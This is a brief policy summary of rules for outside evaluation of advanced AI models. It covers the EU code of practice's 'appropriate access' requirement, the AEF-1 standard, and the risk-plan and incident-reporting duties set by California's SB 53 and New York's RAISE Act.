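Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it must give outside evaluators appropriate access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Charnock and colleagues explain that the vague word "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. A private standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. Evaluators with access may still lack expertise, so readers also need to know who did the testing and how they were qualified.

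California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could therefore follow its plan and still rely on tests that don't support its conclusions. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. Over time, these reports could give evaluators more real cases to compare with their test results.
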